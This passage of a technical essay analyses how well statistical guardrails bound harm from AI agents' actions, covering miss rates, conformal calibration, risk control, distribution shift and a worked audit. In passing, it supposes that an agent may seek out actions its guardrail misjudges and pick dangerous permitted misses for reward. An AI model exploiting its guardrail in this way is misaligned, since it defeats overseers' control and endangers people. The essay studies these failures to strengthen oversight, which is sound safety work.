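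probability of harm from a permitted action ≤ t + share of permitted actions that are misses.

A plausible set that contains T never produces a miss. A developer who has measured only coverage can therefore use the share of cases in which the set leaves out T as an upper bound on the miss rate.

With a threshold of 0.10 and a miss rate of 1%, the limit on risk is 11%. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces the limit to 1.1%, but no threshold can bring it below the miss rate. The actual risk may be lower, because an action can be a miss and still be unlikely to cause harm.

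The miss rate in the inequality is the rate among permitted actions. Most tests count misses among all proposed actions, and the two rates can differ a lot. If 1% of all proposals are misses and the guardrail permits every one of them, the rate among permitted actions depends on how many other actions it permits:

| Share of proposals permitted | Miss rate among permitted actions, at worst |
|---|---|
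| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |

A result close to the worst case is quite possible, because a miss makes the bound too low and the guardrail permits actions with low bounds.

This also limits what a developer can gain from a stricter threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 cuts the share of permitted proposals from 60% to 10%. The limit on harm per permitted action falls only from 11.7% (10% + 1.7%) to 11% (1% + 10%). The limit on harm per proposal falls from 7% to 1.1%, but mostly because the agent does less.

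A guardrail that uses the average doesn't need the miss term. If the posterior is exact and the cases follow the prior, the average harm for an action equals the frequency of harm over such cases, so permitted actions cause harm at most a fraction t of the time. If the posterior is approximate, the developer adds an allowance for ε, the largest error in the probability of any group of hypotheses. A developer who only needs to limit the average risk over many cases may therefore find the average easier to justify than the maximum.

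### How far q may understate the truth

The miss rate depends on whether q keeps the true hypothesis above the cut-off. With an exact posterior, p(T) stays at or above δ × P(T) with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose q understates the true hypothesis by at most a factor c, so that q(T) ≥ p(T)/c. Then, with the same probability,

q(T) ≥ δ × P(T) / c.

Dividing a fixed cut-off by c therefore restores the guarantee, and dividing α by c does the same for the α rule. Both corrections work however much q overstates other hypotheses, as long as it doesn't understate the true one by more than a factor of c.

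A larger c lowers the cut-off, so the set can include more hypotheses. A cut-off of 0.05 admits at most 20 hypotheses, because their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. With c = 10 the cut-off is 0.005 and the limit is 200, and with c = 100 the limit is 2,000. Each extra hypothesis could block a safe action. If q(T) is zero, no finite c is large enough to include T.

Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so c has to hold for every hypothesis that might be. A developer can check c only for hypotheses that someone has thought of. Suppose q gives C, the frozen-valve hypothesis, a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.08, so that c has to be at least 20. The developer can multiply prior by likelihood and find that C should be 0.13 times as probable as A, but under q it is only 0.006 times as probable. That suggests a factor of about 22, which is slightly too high because q also overstates A's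 probability.

### Why a small KL does not supply the factor

A low forward KL does not guarantee a small c. Forward KL is an average of ln(p/q), weighted by p, while c depends on the largest value of p/q. Forward KL can therefore be low even when q greatly understates the probability of a few hypotheses.

Suppose q understates a group of hypotheses a hundredfold, and the group has a total posterior of g. The KL is smallest when q keeps the other hypotheses in proportion, which gives

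KL = g × ln 100 + (1 − g) × ln((1 − g) / (1 − g/100)).

Setting this to 0.1 nats gives g ≈ 0.028. An approximation with a forward KL of only 0.1 can therefore understate 2.8% of the posterior by a factor of 100. That could be 28 hypotheses with a posterior of 0.001 each. (A common shortcut, which uses Pinsker's inequality, gives a ceiling of 7%. It is valid but loose.)

A KL of 0.1 does support the weaker statement that, if the truth is a random draw from p, there is at most a 2.8% chance that q understates its probability by a factor of 100 or more. A developer who sets c to 100 can add this 2.8% to δ and use the sum as the miss rate. Raising c to 10,000 lowers the extra term only to about 1.2%. Reducing it to 0.1% with c = 100 would require a KL below about 0.0036 nats.

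### Choosing the cut-off from simulated cases

Developers can avoid estimating c by choosing the cut-off directly from cases where they know the truth. This method is called conformal calibration, and Patel and colleagues apply it to approximate posteriors.

Suppose the developer wants 99% coverage and simulates 999 cases. In each case they record q(T), the probability that the approximation gave to the hypothesis that produced the data. They rank the 999 values and use the tenth lowest as the cut-off. If a new case comes from the same process, its q(T) is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list. It falls below the cut-off only if it is one of the lowest ten, so the set omits the true hypothesis at most 1% of the time.

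The argument assumes that the cases, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds however good or bad q is, and for any number of simulations. The 1% miss rate is an average over possible calibrations. With 999 cases, about one calibration in twenty gives a cut-off whose true miss rate is above 1.6%.

Conformal calibration can't restore a hypothesis that q has dropped. If q gives the truth almost no probability in 8% of cases, the tenth-lowest value is close to zero. The set then includes nearly every hypothesis, so the harm bound is close to 1 for nearly every action. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the guardrail is useless. The developer can see this failure before deployment.

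Developers usually try several approximations. Patel and colleagues choose the one that gives the smallest sets at the required coverage, then reset its cut-off using a new batch of simulated cases. They need a new batch because the first one influenced the choice, so its cases are no longer exchangeable with future ones.

The guarantee is also marginal. It averages over all kinds of case, so it doesn't ensure the same coverage in the dangerous ones. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can guarantee coverage separately for every possible case from a finite sample. Developers can guarantee it for groups they choose in advance, if each group has enough calibration cases. For a harm bound, the obvious group is the dangerous cases, where h(T) exceeds the threshold. A developer who calibrates only on simulated dangerous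 cases gets a cut-off that keeps the truth in, say, 99% of similar cases.

### Calibrating the harm itself

Coverage is only a means of limiting harm, and a related method limits harm directly. Conformal risk control adjusts a setting until the average of some loss is low enough. For a guardrail, the loss could be h(T) if the guardrail permits the action and 0 if it rejects it. The setting is the plausibility cut-off. With n simulated cases and a loss of at most 1, the developer chooses the least strict cut-off for which

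n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the average loss in the simulations must be at most about 0.9%. This limit is below the target because the next case is unknown and might have the maximum loss. For the same reason, a target of one in a million takes at least 999,999 cases.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the main conditions, which are that the cases are exchangeable and that a stricter setting never increases the loss in any case. A harm bound meets the second condition because lowering the cut-off adds hypotheses, which can only raise the bound and lead to more rejections. It would not meet that condition if the loss also counted harm from rejecting an action, such as venting gas.

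The condition also fails if the target is harm per permitted action, which is probably the figure most operators would ask for. Suppose a guardrail permits 100 actions, two of which are harmful, and a stricter setting permits 20, one of which is harmful. The stricter setting halves the total harm, but the rate among permitted actions rises from 2% to 5%. The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), proves that when a stricter setting can increase the loss, the method can produce an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

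Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- For each setting, use the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out the formula. The guarantee then holds, but the result is very cautious unless the loss already falls fairly steadily.
- Start from the strictest setting and relax it only while the measured risk stays within the target. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, take this approach. They rely on smooth losses and on a calibration procedure whose result changes little when one case changes.
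- Prove that the calibration procedure is stable. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps: a steadily falling loss makes the procedure stable, and stability limits the risk. A procedure that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a cautious decision-maker who knows only a set's coverage, for example that it contains the truth at least 95% of the time, should choose the action with the best worst case over the set. They also show that the best possible cautious policy always has this form if the set is designed for the decision. These results support taking a maximum over a plausible set.

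However, their measure of success is the level of benefit that the decision-maker will reach with 95% probability, so a small loss and an explosion count the same if both fall in the remaining 5% of cases. Their optimal sets also concentrate coverage on the cases where it reduces this benefit least. Including a hypothesis that predicts disaster can force the decision-maker to give up a profitable action, so the optimal set may leave that hypothesis out and cover a less restrictive case more fully. A guardrail against catastrophe therefore needs a separate coverage requirement for dangerous cases.

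### A precedent from nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators already accept a margin based on a limited number of simulations. Engineers must show that a reactor's fuel cladding would stay cool enough if the reactor lost its coolant. They don't know every input exactly, so for each of 59 simulations they draw the uncertain inputs at random from stated distributions. They then compare the highest cladding temperature from all the runs with the regulatory limit, 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C) in the United States.

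Under the 95/95 rule, engineers who make 59 random runs can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs are no hotter than the hottest one they saw. If more than 5% of possible runs were hotter than some temperature, the chance that all 59 stayed below it would be under 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. With 58 runs the chance would be 5.1%, just too high. The rule goes back to work the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941, which Kiyani and colleagues also cite as an origin of prediction sets.

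A developer could apply the same rule by running the guardrail on 59 simulated dangerous cases and recording how far each bound falls below h(T). If the largest shortfall is 0.04, they can be 95% confident that adding 0.04 to every bound will bring it up to h(T) or higher in at least 95% of such cases. Covering 99.9% of cases with the same confidence would take 2,995 runs.

The calculation carries over, but several conditions that make 95% acceptable for a reactor don't:

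- The 5% applies only after an accident that is itself rare. If a reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of losing its coolant in a year, 5% of that would be one in 200,000. A guardrail that checked 1,000 dangerous proposals a day and missed 5% of them would let 50 through every day.
- Engineers have compared their simulations with experiments in test facilities. Developers can't run catastrophes to check a simulator of harm.
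- A reactor doesn't look for inputs that its safety analysis got wrong, but an agent may look for actions that its guardrail gets wrong.
- Reactors have other protection, including a containment building, if the cladding fails. A guardrail may be the last check before an action.

### When conditions change

A measured miss rate holds for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 1% of test cases involve a new kind of action and have a miss rate of 50%, while the other 99% have a miss rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is about 1%. If 20% of the agent's later proposals are of the new kind, the rate rises to about 10%, though the guardrail hasn't changed.

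If a developer can ensure that no kind of case becomes more than β times as common as it was in the test, the miss rate can rise by at most a factor of β. Prinster and colleagues build their method on this idea. They start from a policy (a way of choosing actions) that is known to be safe, and collect data on how often it breaks a constraint. They then let a new policy choose any action at most β times as often as the old one does. If the old policy chooses an action 1% of the time and β is 5, the new one can choose it at most 5% of the time.

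The method uses data from the safe policy to determine how large β can be. It weights each past action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one, and the weighted average of past violations estimates the new policy's risk. It then chooses the largest β that keeps this estimate, plus an allowance for the next case, within the user's limit. In tests on biological molecule design, moderate limits sometimes improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

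Reweighting the safe policy's record has two drawbacks for a harm bound. An action that the safe policy never takes has an infinite ratio, so the method never permits it. If the safe policy has never caused a catastrophe, its record contains no catastrophes to reweight. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same and only the agent changes.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles repeated changes to a controller, the part of a machine that steers it. A margin calibrated for one version is valid only for that version. The next version needs at least the old margin plus M, where M is an upper bound on how far the change can shift the errors. If the old margin is 0.03 and M is 0.02, the new margin must be at least 0.05. This is a sensible rule for a guardrail whose agent is still learning, but the developer would need a value for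 M, which seems hard to find for a neural network that can come up with entirely new plans after an update.

### When the agent chooses among permitted actions

An agent's selection among the actions a guardrail allows can raise the risk even if the mix of proposals stays the same. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions, and the guardrail independently misses each with probability 1%. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. When that happens, the agent will take a dangerous action if dangerous actions bring more reward. To keep the chance of at least one miss at 1%, the miss rate per action would have to be about 0.01%.

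Prinster and colleagues describe the same problem for choosing between policies. Estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the most ambitious one that looks safe tends to select a policy whose risk is underestimated. They also warn that ordinary conformal sets give valid coverage for a fixed policy, but using them to choose the policy invalidates that guarantee. A guardrail uses its plausible set in this way, to decide what the agent may do.

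The 63% figure depends on misses being independent, which is realistic when the system makes a fresh search for every action. If it uses one saved set of hypotheses for all 100 actions, and that set contains T, none of the bounds is too low and the agent has nothing to exploit. If the set lacks T, the agent may find many dangerous actions that look safe. Using a saved set therefore lowers the chance of trouble across the 100 actions from 63% to 1%, but the trouble may be much worse.

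Developers can therefore protect a guardrail against selection by saving the set and measuring how often it contains T. If they measure misses instead, they need to test the worst action a search can find in each simulated case, rather than a random one.

### What LawZero's 2026 argument covers

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle approximation error with conservative margins and abstention. The guardrail subtracts a margin, the Predictor's largest error, from its threshold. The limit on that error holds except with probability β, so β plays the same role as the miss rate. If β is 1% and the guardrail releases a fifth of its answers, the error could exceed the limit for up to 5% of the released answers.

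Bengio and colleagues expect β to approach zero as computing power increases, but they don't say how fast. They compare the rare queries on which the Predictor is still overconfident to an established theory's predictions in untested conditions.

They also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. That works when the Predictor's answers reveal the uncertainty. A system that has dropped C puts the average harm of action 1 at 0.004, and that figure gives no reason to abstain. For future work, Bengio and colleagues propose a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, which would let the guardrail adjust its threshold. To help here, the estimator would have to detect errors that don't show up in training.

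The paper's safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny when harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

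A dropped hypothesis can cause an accident through a single error. Using the same 1% figure, the chance of that error is 1%, so the argument from rarity no longer helps. The paper therefore excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes one-off honest mistakes and calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

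The theorem therefore can't justify a lower miss rate in a safety margin. It doesn't yet give a figure even for coordinated errors because, according to Bengio and colleagues, neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute a claim that they are rare, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior underestimates.

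### A worked audit

In an invented example, a developer permits an action only if the upper bound on its probability of harm is within a threshold of 1%. In 10,000 simulated cases with one proposed action each, the bound was too low 100 times, or in 1% of cases. The developer adds this 1% to the threshold and claims that a permitted action causes harm with probability at most 2%.

An auditor first asks how many of the misses the guardrail permitted. It permitted 2,000 actions, and 60 of them (3%) were misses, so the limit is 4%.

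The auditor then compares the test with the planned use. In the test, 500 of the 10,000 proposals were of a kind nobody had tried before. The guardrail permitted 100 of these, 40 of them misses. It permitted 1,900 of the 9,500 ordinary proposals, 20 of them misses. In use, the developer expects 20% of proposals to be new. The share of all proposals that are permitted misses is then

0.20 × 40/500 + 0.80 × 20/9,500 ≈ 1.8%.

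The guardrail still permits 20% of proposals, so about 8.8% of permitted actions are misses.

Finally, the auditor checks how the agent uses the guardrail. The agent submits ten proposals for each task and carries out the permitted one with the highest expected reward. The chance that at least one of the ten is a permitted miss is at most ten times 1.77%, or about 18%.

| What the figure allows for | Misses | Limit on harm |
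|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 1% of proposals | 2% |
| Permitted actions only | 3% of permitted actions | 4% |
| More new actions in use | 8.8% of permitted actions | 9.8% |
| Ten proposals per task | up to 18% of tasks | about 19% per task |

These are measured rates, and sampling error makes the limits higher. For example, if 60 of 2,000 permitted actions are misses, the measured miss rate is 3%, but its 95% upper limit is 3.7%.

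The developer can fairly object that the table treats every miss as certain harm. The simulations recorded h(T), which averaged 0.25 over the permitted misses. Under test conditions, the limit is then about 0.97 × 1% + 3% × 0.25 ≈ 1.7%, so the original claim holds. With more new actions, the limit rises to about 3.1% and the claim fails. The auditor shouldn't apply the 0.25 to the last row, because an agent that picks the most rewarding action may also pick the most dangerous misses.

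To support 2% per task without relying on that average, the developer would have to show that permitted misses affect at most 1% of tasks. With ten proposals per task, that means at most 0.1% of proposals. The developer could show this with 95% confidence by testing about 3,000 new simulated proposals and finding no permitted misses, if the proposals had the same mix as the real ones and the agent searched for them in the same way. The developer would have to repeat the test after any update to the agent or the guardrail.

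Even then, the claim would depend on the simulator. If no simulated plant has a valve that sticks in frost, the 2% doesn't account for one. The developer should therefore state the margin with its conditions: at most 2% per task, with 95% confidence, for this version of the agent and for hazards the simulator can represent.
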